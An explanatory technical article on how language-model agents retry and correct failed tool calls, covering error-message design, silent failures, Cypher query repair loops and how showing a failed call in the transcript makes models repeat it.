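# How language-model agents correct their tool calls from error messages and feedback

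## Tool calls, their inputs and the ways they fail

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. Almost any software with an input and an output can serve as a tool, including a calculator, a search engine, a company database or a program that runs code. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a *tool call*, which consists of the tool's name and a *tool input*. The input is whatever the tool needs to run, such as a few arguments, a search query or sometimes a whole program. Ordinary software around the model, called the *harness*, runs the call and returns the result to the model.

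Tool calls often fail, and an agent can usually try again. Most methods for improving the retry rely on *feedback*, which here means any information about an attempt that reaches the model afterwards. The model reads the feedback and rewrites the input. Whether this helps depends on why the first call failed, since a badly written input is only one possible cause.

### One call from start to finish

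Suppose that on Saturday, 5 December 2026, a user asks a calendar assistant to schedule a review for next Tuesday. Along with the request, the harness sends the model a description of each tool it may use. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, such a description includes a name, an account of what the tool does, and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, with the type of each and a note of which ones the tool requires. The model answers with a call:

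`create_event(title='Review', date='next Tuesday')`

At this point the calendar is unchanged. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works* that "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness extracts the tool's name and arguments from the text. It may also check them with a *validator*, code outside the model that accepts or rejects a call. Then it passes the arguments to the calendar software, which in this example accepts dates only in the form YYYY-MM-DD. The calendar rejects "next Tuesday" and returns an error message that gives the required format.

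The harness now adds the call and the error to the *transcript*, the running record that the model reads before it acts, and runs the model again. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a version in which the application sends back the tool definitions, the user's original prompt, the call and the tool's output together. If the model writes `date='2026-12-08'` this time, the calendar creates the event. On the next pass, the model replies to the user instead of making another call, and the loop ends.

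A model can use an error message to correct a tool call only if the harness passes the message on. The Model Context Protocol used to be unclear about whether an invalid argument was a protocol error, which the surrounding software handles, often without showing it to the model, or a tool execution error, which reaches the model as a result. The proposal to fix this, the Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, describes a flight-booking tool that rejects departure dates in the past. When users gave only a day and a month, the coding assistant Cursor typically filled in 2024, then sent the same request three times because the model never received the reason for the refusal. Changes published in November (Model Context Protocol, 2025) classify rejected inputs as tool execution errors so that the model can correct itself.

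### What has to be right for the output to be right

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives notation for locating a failure. The task is *x*, the tool input is *i*, the context (instructions, tool documentation, earlier steps and any feedback so far) is *c*, the tool is *t* and the tool's output is *o*. The model uses *o* to produce its final answer, *ŷ*. A star marks the correct value of each, so *o\** is the output that a correct call to a correct tool would have returned. In the calendar example, *x* is the user's request, *i* is the pair of arguments and *o* is whatever the calendar returns.

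Small deviations are often harmless, so Sun and colleagues introduce an error threshold, ε. Let *d* measure the distance between two values and let *s* be the score on the task. An output error is critical when

*d*(*o*, *o\**) > ε, and it then follows that *s*(*ŷ* | *o*) < *s*(*ŷ* | *o\**).

Beyond the threshold, the wrong output makes the final answer worse. Their example is a household robot whose object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. That error can ruin a task that involves the tomato, while a mistake about the bread on the same counter may do no harm. For the calendar, writing the title "review" in lower case is within tolerance, but a date one day off is not.

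The output stays within its threshold when three things do:

*d*(*i*, *i\**) < ε*ᵢ* and *d*(*c*, *c\**) < ε*꜀* and *d*(*t*, *t\**) < ε*ₜ* ⟹ *d*(*o*, *o\**) < ε

The paper's text uses "if and only if" here, which is too strong because a calculator that multiplies the wrong number by zero still returns the right answer. The one-way arrow in the paper's formula is the safer reading.

Each condition can fail in the running example. "Next Tuesday" is a faulty input. If the transcript does not contain today's date, the context is at fault, and the model may write a correctly formatted date but guess the year. If a time-zone bug files every event one day early, the tool is at fault, even if the call is correct. The conditions are not independent, since a gap in the context tends to show up as a mistake in the input. Sun and colleagues describe similar input and tool failures for real tools. A web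 search can fail because the query is ambiguous or because the database is incomplete, and text recognition can fail because the photograph is blurred or because the software misreads a sharp one.

An agent cannot compute any of these distances while it works, because it would need *o\**, and if it had *o\** it would have no reason to call the tool. Sun and colleagues' framework instead divides the work into three steps: noticing that the output is badly wrong, working out whether *i*, *c* or *t* caused the error, and choosing a repair that fits.

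Sun and colleagues sort the repairs into two groups. *Refinement* corrects the input or the context, for example by changing "next Tuesday" to "2026-12-08" or adding today's date to the transcript. *Replacement* changes the tool. A programmer might fix the time-zone bug, or the agent might switch to another calendar service or hand the job to a person. If the tool is a trained model, replacement can also mean giving it worked examples or combining several of its predictions. Sun and colleagues think refinement suits language models well because these models accept text feedback of any length, though corrections in other forms, such as better lighting for an image, remain an open problem.

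A repair from the wrong group mostly wastes effort. For example, improving how the agent writes dates won't fix the time-zone bug. The agent could ask for the 9th to get the 8th, but that workaround will give the wrong date once someone fixes the calendar.

### Malformed inputs and well-formed mistakes

A *malformed* input breaks the tool's stated rules. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists the common kinds: a parameter of the wrong type, a parameter the model invented, and a value outside the permitted list. These usually raise an error because a validator catches them or the tool cannot run on them. Developers can prevent many of them. For example, OpenAI's strict mode forces the arguments to fit the schema, provided the schema uses only features the mode supports.

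A tool call can fit its schema and still fail. If the schema for `create_event` declares the date only as a string, "next Tuesday" fits it, and only the calendar's own code will reject it. The flight-booking proposal gives a subtler example. A schema can describe the pattern of a date but cannot require the date to be in the future. The tool has to check that when the call arrives.

Some mistakes pass every check. If the model had written `date='2026-12-15'`, the calendar would have created an event a week late and reported success. The date is a future Tuesday in the right format, but the user meant the 8th. *ToolCritic* (2025) divides the mistakes that models make with tools in conversation into eight types. It traces errors in required arguments mainly to misunderstanding what the user wants or failing to match the input to the tool's specification. A validator that has only the specification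 can catch a mismatch with it, but can't check whether the input is what the user meant.

So malformed inputs usually produce errors, and well-formed inputs with the wrong content often do not. Sun and colleagues say much the same, and the tendency is sound, but some malformed inputs also produce no error. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial web services that agents use as tools, describes a "silent drop", in which the service discards a filter it cannot use and returns a plausible but larger set of results. A calendar search that behaved this way would respond to `date='next Tuesday'` with the events of every day and no sign that it had ignored the date.

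### Loud and silent failures

A *loud failure* is one that the tool reports with an explicit error. A *silent failure* is a wrong result that looks normal and carries no error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) produced both kinds by altering what tools returned to agents. Three of the alterations were loud: a timeout, an unavailable tool, and a renamed parameter, which made the tool reject the old name as unknown. In the silent one, the call succeeded but the agent received a value of the right type and shape with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent. Some papers use "quiet" or "implicit" instead of "silent", but the idea has been stable since 2024. *RITE* (2026), which tests shopping agents, still uses Sun and colleagues' criterion that an output can fit its schema and be wrong without raising an exception.

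It is better to treat the cause of a failure separately from whether it produces an error message. Sun and colleagues write that error messages often accompany input errors, while most failures of the tool itself are silent. This fits calculators and code interpreters, where a bad input tends to be a syntax error, but it fits less well when the tool changes records. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected mistakes that agents had made in their own attempts at customer-service and app tasks, and they observe that such mistakes usually bring no error. For example, an agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line gets a success message. A call can also produce an error message when the input is correct, as with Kraishan's timeouts.

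Silent failures do damage because later calls use their results. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents on large collections of tools. After a silent failure, models passed the wrong value to a later call in 42.2% of cases, with rates of 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. After an explicit error the rate was zero, which is unsurprising because an error message can rarely be used as an argument. When a wrong value is passed on, the later call is well-formed but wrong, and an agent that looks for the cause in that call won't find it there.

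### Repeat, correct or stop

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next.

| Kind of error | Right next action | Example from Woo and colleagues | Calendar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Repeat the same call | Dropped connection, rate limit | The calendar service is briefly down |
| Fixable | Call again with the value corrected | A text edit whose search string is empty | The date is not in the form YYYY-MM-DD |
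| Unrecoverable | Stop and tell the user | Permission denied | The user may read this calendar but not change it |
| Ambiguous | Depends on the case | Missing file | The calendar in the call does not exist |

The error in the running example is fixable because the message contains the information the model needs. If the calendar had returned only "Bad request", the same mistake would have been ambiguous, so the row an error belongs in depends partly on the wording of its message.

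Repeating a call after a timeout is risky because the first call may have succeeded even though no answer arrived in time. If a calendar has already saved a review, for example, a second identical call may add it again. Woo and colleagues therefore advise repeating a call only if it just reads data, is harmless to run twice, or goes to a system that filters out duplicates. In other cases, someone has to check first whether the original call went through.

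It can be hard to tell whether an error is unrecoverable. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether a fix existed for each of 129 agent mistakes. They carried out a working fix for 57, proved from the environment's code that 15 could not be fixed, and left the other 57 as unknown. These mistakes had already taken effect, which makes them harder to judge than a refused call. But the researchers could read the code, while an agent usually has only a line or two of error text to judge from.

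The ambiguous row also counts against the claim in *Tools Fail* that explicit error signals can remove the need to detect the failure, find its cause and choose a repair. A missing-file error shows that something failed, but the agent still has to work out whether the path was wrong, an earlier step never created the file, or the file was never supposed to exist.

Woo and colleagues' scheme assumes that a failed call returns an error message. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also covers silent failures. It classifies failures as explicit or implicit (silent), and as transient or permanent, and reports recovery rates 37.15% lower for implicit failures. A silent failure can be transient, in which case repeating the call would fix it, but an agent that hasn't noticed the failure has no reason to try again.

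### Where feedback comes from

Information for a rewrite can come from four sources. The first is the tool, through its error message or its ordinary output. The second is the model itself, as in Self-Refine, where a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own draft. The third is an earlier attempt, as in Reflexion, where the agent writes down a lesson after failing and reads it before the next try. The fourth is a person or another model.

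Sources of feedback differ in the information they provide. The calendar can supply the date format, which the model may not have known, but not which Tuesday the user meant. The model's own criticism adds no outside information, though it may catch a mistake that was detectable from what the model already had. Kraishan observes that Self-Refine and Reflexion both assume the problem has already been detected, which is the hard part when a failure is silent. If the model books the review for 15 December instead of the 8th, the calendar returns no error, and the first feedback may come from the user who turns up on the 8th.

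## Correcting a call from the tool's error message

An error message is often the easiest feedback to get, because the tool produces it anyway. The harness needs a loop that returns the error to the model and prompts it for another call, with a rule for when to stop.

### The repair loop

With a budget of *B* calls, the loop runs like this:

```
repeat up to B times:
    call = model(task, transcript)
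    error = check(call)
    if no error:
        output, error = run(call)
    if no error:
        return output
    add call and error to transcript
report the failure to the user
```

The calendar request shows how this works with *B* = 3. The first call, with `date='next Tuesday'`, passes the schema check and fails in the calendar as before, so the harness adds the call and the error to the transcript. The model then works out the right day but writes it as `08/12/2026`. The calendar returns the same message, and the transcript now holds two failed calls. On the third pass the model writes `2026-12-08`, the calendar creates the event and the loop ends. If that call had also failed, the harness would have stopped and reported that there was no booking.

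The loop checks only whether a call returns an error, so a well-formed call with the wrong date would have ended it on the first pass.

Code should count the retries and decide whether to accept an answer. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, argue that a model managing its own retries has to keep track of the workflow while it writes the next attempt, and that its statement that it has finished is not an independent check. In their harness, only outside validators can accept an answer.

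Programming was an early use of this loop because interpreters and tests already produce detailed messages. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), Xinyun Chen and colleagues described a version usually called Self-Debugging. The model writes a program and the harness runs it. If the program fails, the harness puts it back into the prompt with the messages from its tests. The model can also explain its code in words before rewriting it, which helps when there are no tests to run.

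Later agents use much the same design. The slide editor in *Talk to Your Slides* (Jung, Cho et al., 2025) writes Python code to change a PowerPoint file. When the code fails, the system adds the code and the error to the original input and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. With DeepSeek V3, 96.8% of edits ran successfully, compared with 77.3% for a baseline that wrote code straight from the instruction. The full system also parses the slides and plans the edit, so the difference can't be attributed to the retry loop alone.

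A fixed limit on repair attempts is a crude stopping rule, because a model can repeat the same mistake until it reaches the limit. *CypherGuard* (Chen and Ozsoy, 2026) allows three rounds of repair for a database query but stops sooner if the rewrite is empty, unchanged or the same as an earlier query, or if the model gives the same diagnosis twice in a row. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026) gives the model its earlier attempts and instructs it not to repeat them. How well that works may depend on where and how the transcript shows the failed call, which the next section covers.

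### Checks before the tool runs

A call that breaks a known rule can be rejected before it reaches the tool. Checking first avoids pointless requests to a shared or metered service and lets the developer decide what the error message contains. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate every tool input.

A database query can be checked far more thoroughly than a calendar date. Much of the detailed evidence on repair loops comes from queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases. A graph database stores things such as films and people as labelled nodes, and the connections between them as relationships. Its schema lists its labels, relationship types and properties. A Cypher query is also a tool input, but it is longer than a date and can contain more kinds of errors.

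Tomczak (2026), in *CYGNET*, puts four checks in front of such a database:

1. Simple pattern matching compares the names in the query with the schema.
2. A parser examines the query's grammar and the types of its values.
3. The database's planner works out how it would run the query, without running it. The command for this is EXPLAIN.
4. The query runs on a miniature copy of the database with one dummy node per label, and the system then undoes any changes.

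The whole chain takes a median of 5.6 milliseconds. If a query asks for nodes labelled `Smaple`, the error identifies the unknown label, suggests `Sample`, and lists the labels that exist.

Tomczak measured what the chain catches by planting errors in queries generated from templates. The chain caught every syntax error and every violation of a database constraint. It caught 48% of the errors that replaced one real label with another in queries with no relationships, and none of the errors that replaced the correct property with another valid one. No check that has only the schema can detect this last kind of error.

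A check can also flag a valid query by mistake. Tomczak's chain flagged none of the valid queries in the template set, but it flagged 39 of 683 valid queries from an outside collection because its parser did not support some newer Cypher syntax. In a repair loop, such a mistake would send a working query back to the model for correction.

Sometimes code can make the correction without another model call. Chen and Ozsoy's system checks a draft query for relationship types missing from the schema. If the query connects films to genres through `inGenre`, and the schema declares only `hasGenre` between those two labels, the system substitutes `hasGenre`. It also reverses an arrow if the schema rules out its direction. These fixes are safest when the schema leaves one possible answer. A harness could convert "next Tuesday" into a date in the same way, but people disagree about which day that phrase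 means, and a silent conversion would hide the fact that the harness had guessed.

### How protocols and frameworks mark an error

The harness needs a reliable way to tell a failed result from a successful one. In the Model Context Protocol's specification of July 2026, a tool that fails returns an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true and an error message in its text. Tools use this format for rejected inputs, failures of an underlying service and broken business rules. The specification recommends that client software pass these results to the model.

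Protocol errors, which cover unknown tools, requests that don't have the required structure, and server errors, are sent separately. Clients may show them to the model, but the specification warns that recovery is less likely. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, however, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". So depending on the client, an agent that calls `create_events` instead of `create_event` may not learn of its mistake. It seems wrong to treat an unknown tool as a protocol error, because a model that can see the right name can easily correct a misspelled one.

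The specification gives a good sample message for a rejected flight date: "Invalid departure date: must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025." The message explains what was wrong with the input and also supplies the current date, which may have been missing from the transcript. The specification gives similar advice for temporary identifiers, such as the ID of a shopping basket. If the basket has expired, the error should make that clear so that the model can create a new one.

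Anthropic's interface has an equivalent flag, `is_error`. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example in which the application returns the flag with the message "Error: Missing required 'location' parameter", and Claude tries again with the missing value filled in. According to the same page, Claude makes two or three corrected attempts at an invalid call before it apologises to the user, so the number of retries depends partly on the model, whatever limit the harness sets. The page also notes that a missing parameter usually means Claude had too little information, and advises developers to write fuller tool descriptions. Unlike an error message, which corrects a single call, a better description can prevent the mistake in every later conversation.

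Agent frameworks add handlers on top of these flags. Woo and colleagues surveyed them in October 2026:

- Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model to reflect on.
- LangChain supplies separate components for handling tool errors and for retrying tools.
- OpenAI's Agents SDK turns an exception in a tool into a message to the model, through a function the developer can replace.
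- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets developers attach a script that adds context after a failed call.

Woo and colleagues found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers. The message has to indicate whether the model should repeat the call, correct it or stop, because a true-or-false flag doesn't.

### What the message has to contain

Ray and Goyal tested this by changing only the message in the loop. They generated 50 games with TextWorld, a program that produces text adventures, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model submitted a plan of up to four commands, which the game ran from the beginning, and only a win counted as success. If a plan was rejected, the model could try again, up to four calls in total. They used two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable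 next token.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The four versions of the feedback would then be:

- **Raw message:** "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." (The count starts at zero.)
- **Location and rejected command:** a short record in JSON, a common data format, with the position of the failure and the text `open chest`.
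- **Alternatives in prose:** the position, the rejected command and up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, in ordinary sentences.
- **Alternatives in JSON:** the same three pieces of information as named fields, with a label for the type of failure.

All four retries also included the rejected plan. The list of valid commands contained `take spork from type 4 chest`. When the model was given the JSON version, it put that command into its next plan and won.

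The table gives wins out of 50. The "later" columns exclude games each model won on its first call, before it had any feedback.

| Feedback | Qwen, first call | Qwen, later | Qwen, total | Llama, first call | Llama, later | Llama, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command | 11 | 7 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Alternatives in prose | 9 | 26 | 35 | 6 | 23 | 29 |
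| Alternatives in JSON | 9 | 27 | 36 | 7 | 22 | 29 |

Nearly all the improvement came from listing the alternatives. With the raw message, Qwen went on to win 6 of the 42 games it had not won immediately. With the alternatives listed in JSON, it went on to win 27 of 41. The 95% intervals for the overall gain are wide but well above zero, at 28 to 60 percentage points for Qwen and 28 to 56 for Llama.

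The weak result for location is not very surprising, because the raw message already contained the number of the failed command and the model could see the plan. The second version restated this information more tidily, so the experiment doesn't test how much a location helps when the original message lacks one. A compiler error without a line number would be a fairer test.

The prose and JSON versions performed within one game of each other for both models. The JSON version needed somewhat fewer calls, 130 against 147 for Qwen and 149 against 161 for Llama, but it also included the extra failure label, so the reduction may not come from the format.

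Extra calls helped little when a model received only the raw message. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2, whether they had four, six or eight calls. With alternatives in JSON, Llama went from 9 wins at four calls to 11 at six. Ray and Goyal also ran Qwen on 20 games three times, with some randomness in its output. Qwen won 5 or 6 games per run with the raw message and 13 to 16 with the versions that included alternatives, so the advantage of including alternatives does not depend on greedy decoding.

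These games are unusually well suited to lists because a player has only so many valid moves, and in a two-step quest a list of a dozen may well include the winning one. Few tools have so few valid inputs. A calendar tool could respond to an unknown calendar name by listing the user's calendars, but it can't list every acceptable date. It can give the date format instead, which also narrows the choice. When a validator can't list alternatives, Ray and Goyal advise having it report only the information it has.

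### Raw errors and hints written by a model

Some systems make extra model calls to produce better error messages. Prokopiou and colleagues tested whether those calls were worth making. Their system, LAST-CQ, turns questions into Cypher queries and can run with or without each of its parts.

A model writes a query from the question and the schema. The database then plans the query with EXPLAIN and runs it with a limit of one row. If the query returns a row, the system makes no further model calls. If the query fails, one model call breaks it into parts, ordinary code compares those parts with the schema, and a second model call turns any violations into hints. A correcting model then rewrites the query from the hints, the schema and the record of earlier attempts. The system allows two rounds of this. If the query still returns nothing, the system adds six fixed hints, such as ignoring differences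 between upper and lower case, and makes one more rewrite.

The paper follows one real query for each kind of hint. In the first, a user asks for the average star rating of businesses by year. The model writes `YEAR(r.date)`, which is a function in SQL, the language of relational databases, but not in Cypher. EXPLAIN rejects the query, a model-written hint supplies the Cypher equivalent, and the rewritten query uses `date(r.date).year`. In the second, a user asks for three articles that mention new energy technologies. The query is valid but finds nothing, because it does a case-sensitive search for the phrase in an organisation's name. This time the hint is one of the six fixed ones. It suggests a search that ignores case, and the rewritten query uses one.

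Prokopiou and colleagues ran the system on 2,471 questions with live databases, using six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Across all six models, 1,917 queries failed at the first attempt, and the loop recovered 1,799 of them. The paper's headline figure, 91.7%, is the average of the six models' recovery rates.

"Recovered" here means that the query returned at least one row, whether or not the rows were right. Only about 21% of the corrected queries matched the reference result exactly by the paper's approximate measure, which is harsh because it would reject a correct answer with an extra column. One of the researchers also labelled 122 corrected queries by hand, without seeing the verdicts of the model that had judged them, and found 57 correct, 23 partly correct and 42 wrong. The sample is small and comes from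 two of the models, but it suggests that the loop is much better at getting queries to return rows than at making them correct.

The recovery measure can count a mistake as a success. For 230 of the 1,917 corrected queries, the right result was empty. Someone who asks which meetings they have on a free day should get an empty list, but LAST-CQ treats an empty result as a failure and rewrites the query to try to get a result that isn't empty.

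To test the hints, the researchers replaced them with the database's own error text and kept everything else the same, including the checks, the retry limit and the record of earlier attempts. The raw errors worked almost as well, with exact matches on 19.9% of the corrected queries, compared with 20.9% for the written hints. The hints did better for four models, the same for GPT-4o-mini and worse for DeepSeek. On questions whose correct answer was not empty, the raw errors led to slightly more overlap with the reference result, scoring 0.365 against 0.350 for the hints.

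Prokopiou and colleagues separately tested whether the two methods were equal, using 214 pairs of results, because a small difference in averages doesn't prove that they are. They could rule out a difference larger than 0.075 on a score from 0 to 1. Since both methods scored only about 0.2, either could still have a fairly large relative advantage.

The researchers conclude that detecting a failed call and sending it back for another try matters more than polishing the feedback. The claim about detecting and retrying goes a little beyond their evidence, because they did not test a retry with no error text. Their experiment shows that written hints add little to a raw error message, but not how much the raw message itself contributes.

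The full loop raised average overlap with the reference results from 0.459 for a single attempt to 0.473, a modest gain of about 3%. The paper also reports a gain of 12.3%, which assumes that every query the loop corrected would otherwise have scored zero. Much of the repair work was for one weak model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which produced 1,128 of the 1,917 failures.

Another experiment replaced correction with three queries sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. The system used the first query that returned anything. Compared with a single ordinary attempt, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.527 to 0.467 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.418 to 0.373. However, the system accepted the first sample for 79% to 91% of the questions, so the drop may mostly be due to the higher temperature. The result is therefore weak evidence against fresh attempts in general, which a later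 section compares with refinement using the same resources.

### Why the two results can both hold

A better message multiplied the number of later wins in the TextWorld games but barely mattered in LAST-CQ. The most likely explanation is that the better message contained new information in TextWorld and very little in LAST-CQ, though neither study tested this.

LAST-CQ's correcting model always had the schema in its prompt. If a query used a label that does not exist, a raw error identifying that label could be enough, because the model could choose a valid one from the schema. A hint based on the same schema would mostly repeat what was already in the prompt. In TextWorld, the valid commands depended on where earlier commands had left the player, and the raw error message gave the model no way to look them up.

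LAST-CQ's results by type of error fit this account. Among the failures that Prokopiou and colleagues could classify, the system recovered from 88% of 75 schema violations, where the prompt listed the valid names. It recovered from none of 31 pure syntax errors, and the schema doesn't describe Cypher's grammar. The samples are small, though, and a model that writes broken syntax may simply be bad at Cypher.

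Tomczak gave five Google models up to three attempts to repair each of 98 broken queries, and compared several ways of presenting the error, all of which included schema information. A query counted as repaired if it passed the checks, whether or not it answered the question. With the raw database error and a summary of the schema, the models repaired 75.1% of the queries on average. With the same summary and a prose message, they repaired 87.6%. With the most elaborate version, which combined selected parts of the schema with structured error information, they repaired 89.0%.

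Prokopiou and colleagues cite this work as independent support, because plain prose did nearly as well as the elaborate version. But that prose came from the checking system's own record, which can include suggested corrections and valid names, rather than from a raw database error. So Tomczak's result agrees with TextWorld that prose works about as well as structured data, but it counts against the idea that raw errors are good enough whenever the schema is in the prompt. Pointing to the relevant name seems to help some models even when they could have found it themselves.

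How much prose helps compared with raw errors depends on the model. Gemma 4 31B repaired 44.9% of the queries with raw errors and 75.5% with prose, while Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 92.9% and 98.0%. The averages excluding Gemma were 82.7% and 90.6%. Tomczak attributes most of the differences between methods to whether the model replied in the required format, and less to the quality of its repairs.

A schema leaves out some useful information, such as how the database spells country names. When a query returns no rows, Chen and Ozsoy's CypherGuard looks up similar stored values and adds them to the correction prompt. For example, a search for films from "United States" returned nothing, and the lookup found that the database stores "United States of America". Removing these lookups lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points overall. The loss was 4.9 points on the hardest of the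 seven test databases, and there was no loss on one other.

This suggests that a tool's error message should include whatever the model needs to correct the call and may not have. If the calendar tool's description already gives the date format, a message that identifies the bad date may be enough. If the model has asked for a calendar called "Work" and the user's calendars are "Office" and "Home", the message should include those two names.

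### Failures that produce no message

Even a very good error message helps only with failures that some check detects. Ray and Goyal ran a small test of this limit on 15 problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. They let the loop run one visible test per problem and kept the full set of tests hidden for the final scoring. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test on all 15 problems, so the loop had no errors to return and never used any of the four kinds of feedback being compared. One of those answers failed the hidden tests, so the score was 14 out of 15 for every kind of feedback.

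The share of database queries that fail with an error can be very small. Tomczak ran five models on 2,348 questions from CypherBench, a public test of writing Cypher queries. Only 0.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's queries failed to run, but about 15% of its answers were wrong. Adding the checks and the repair loop changed the five models' accuracy by between −0.01 and +1.35 percentage points. About 19% of Gemma 4 26B's queries failed to run, but the loop raised its accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.4%. In the separate test on 98 broken queries, the same model had repaired 93% with the same method. Most of its repaired queries on CypherBench must therefore have run but returned the wrong rows, unless the checks missed the broken ones.

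A system can catch more failures by treating signs other than error messages as errors. CypherGuard starts a repair when a query returns nothing as well as when it fails to run. For an empty result, it first reverses the direction of the relationships in the query and keeps the change if the query then returns data. If that doesn't work, it gives the model a list of 32 common faults and asks it to choose one, state the cause and write a new query. On CypherBench, the complete system raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 63.4% to 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.8% to 94.7%.

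Only part of that gain comes from the repair loop. CypherGuard also gives the model worked examples and a set of rules, which another model derived from earlier mistakes on different databases. When Chen and Ozsoy removed one component at a time, removing the loop lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 10.8 points, more than removing any other component did. Without CypherGuard, only 6.5% of the model's queries failed to run, so a good part of the loop's benefit probably comes from responding to queries that ran but returned nothing.

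On a second set of 1,003 questions, the whole system gained less, 9.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and Ozsoy had removed questions whose reference query returned nothing from that set, so the results don't measure how often the loop replaces a correct empty answer with a wrong one.

Other wrong queries run without an error and return a plausible answer. Asked how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with, a model wrote a query that ignored the direction of the relationship. The database usually stores each relationship twice, once from each country, so the query counted partners twice. CypherGuard catches this mistake by measuring the database in advance. It found that 95.2% of these relationships had a match in the opposite direction, so it makes such queries count in one direction only. It has no comparable measurement for most mistakes. With GPT-5.4-mini,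 the complete system still got 270 of the 2,348 CypherBench questions wrong, mostly because queries ran normally but returned the wrong rows.

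## How the failed call is shown to the model

When a tool call fails with an error, most harnesses add the call and the error to the end of the transcript and run the model again, as in the repair loop above. The error may contain what the model needs to correct the call. But the transcript now also contains the full wrong call, and language models tend to reuse text in their context, so keeping the call there can make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

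### Corrective gain

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, compared how likely a model was to write a failed call before the attempt with how likely it was once the harness had recorded the failure. The difference between the two logarithms is the *corrective gain*:

*G* = log *p*(failed call | transcript before the attempt) − log *p*(failed call | transcript with the call and its error)

The record is meant to make the model less likely to repeat the failed call. *G* is positive if it does this and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

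These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the *nat*, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. Suppose the calendar assistant has a 1% chance of writing `create_event(title='Review', date='next Tuesday')` before its first attempt, and a 10% chance once that call and its error are in the transcript. The logarithms are −4.6 and −2.3, so *G* is −2.3 nats.

Gumaan measured *G* in six small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, using a simulated office with twelve tools, including a calendar and an address book. To give every model the same failures, Gumaan broke correct calls in fixed ways, for example by dropping a required argument, misspelling the tool's name or writing a date the way a person would.

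The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats, meaning the failed call became about 35 million times as likely. The factor can be this large because the exact wording of a whole call is very improbable to begin with. Per token, the gain was −1.03 nats, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average.

Gumaan also compared four candidate calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call again, token for token, in 19% of cases, up from none before the failure. The three SmolLM2 models produced nearly all of these repeats, at rates of 27% to 43%. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated the call in 3% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did, although probability shifted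 toward the failed call in all six models.

### Copying and meaning

A failure record puts the words of the call into the transcript and also marks the call as a failure. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded.", and measured the probability of the failed call again. That gives two terms:

copying = log *p*(failed call | call and neutral reply) − log *p*(failed call | transcript before the attempt)

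meaning = log *p*(failed call | call and error) − log *p*(failed call | call and neutral reply)

These terms sum to −*G*. The sign is negative because *G* is positive when the probability falls, while the terms are positive when it rises.

Copying averaged about 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. Meaning averaged about +2.8 nats, so the error message made the failed call slightly *more* likely. Gumaan suggests this is because the message mentions the tool and the argument again. In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs using the interpreter's error output. The meaning term was slightly negative there, as it should be, but copying far outweighed it, so the failed program still became more likely.

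One control supports the copying explanation. When the transcript showed a different wrong call as the failure, the log-probability of the original wrong call was 13.7 nats lower than when the transcript showed the original. Most of the effect therefore depends on the transcript containing that particular call, not just any failed call.

The wording of the error had little effect on the probability that the model would repeat the failed call. Cutting the error to a bare category made no measurable difference, nor did adding the tool's signature and a hint. Quoting the failed call in the error raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7 nats, and a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.3. In TextWorld, a list of valid commands helped a great deal. The two results are compatible because Gumaan's measure tracks only the failed call, and a useful hint can still raise the probability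 of the right one.

### Four remedies, tested on a very small model

Gumaan compared four ways to prevent repeats.

- **Describe the failure without the call.** The harness writes something like "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted". It builds this from the type of error, so it needs no extra model call.
- **Ban the string.** The software that picks the model's tokens blocks the last token of a failed call whenever the model has written everything before it. A corrected call that starts the same way remains possible.
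- **Instruct the model.** The system prompt says not to repeat a call that has failed.
- **Delete the attempt.** The harness removes the call and the error, and the model starts again from the earlier transcript.

Describing the failure instead of showing the call removed 76% of the rise in probability. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call. Telling the model not to repeat the call had no measurable effect on the probability. However, a description can leave out too much. In the calendar example, replacing the error message with "badly formatted" would lose the required date format.

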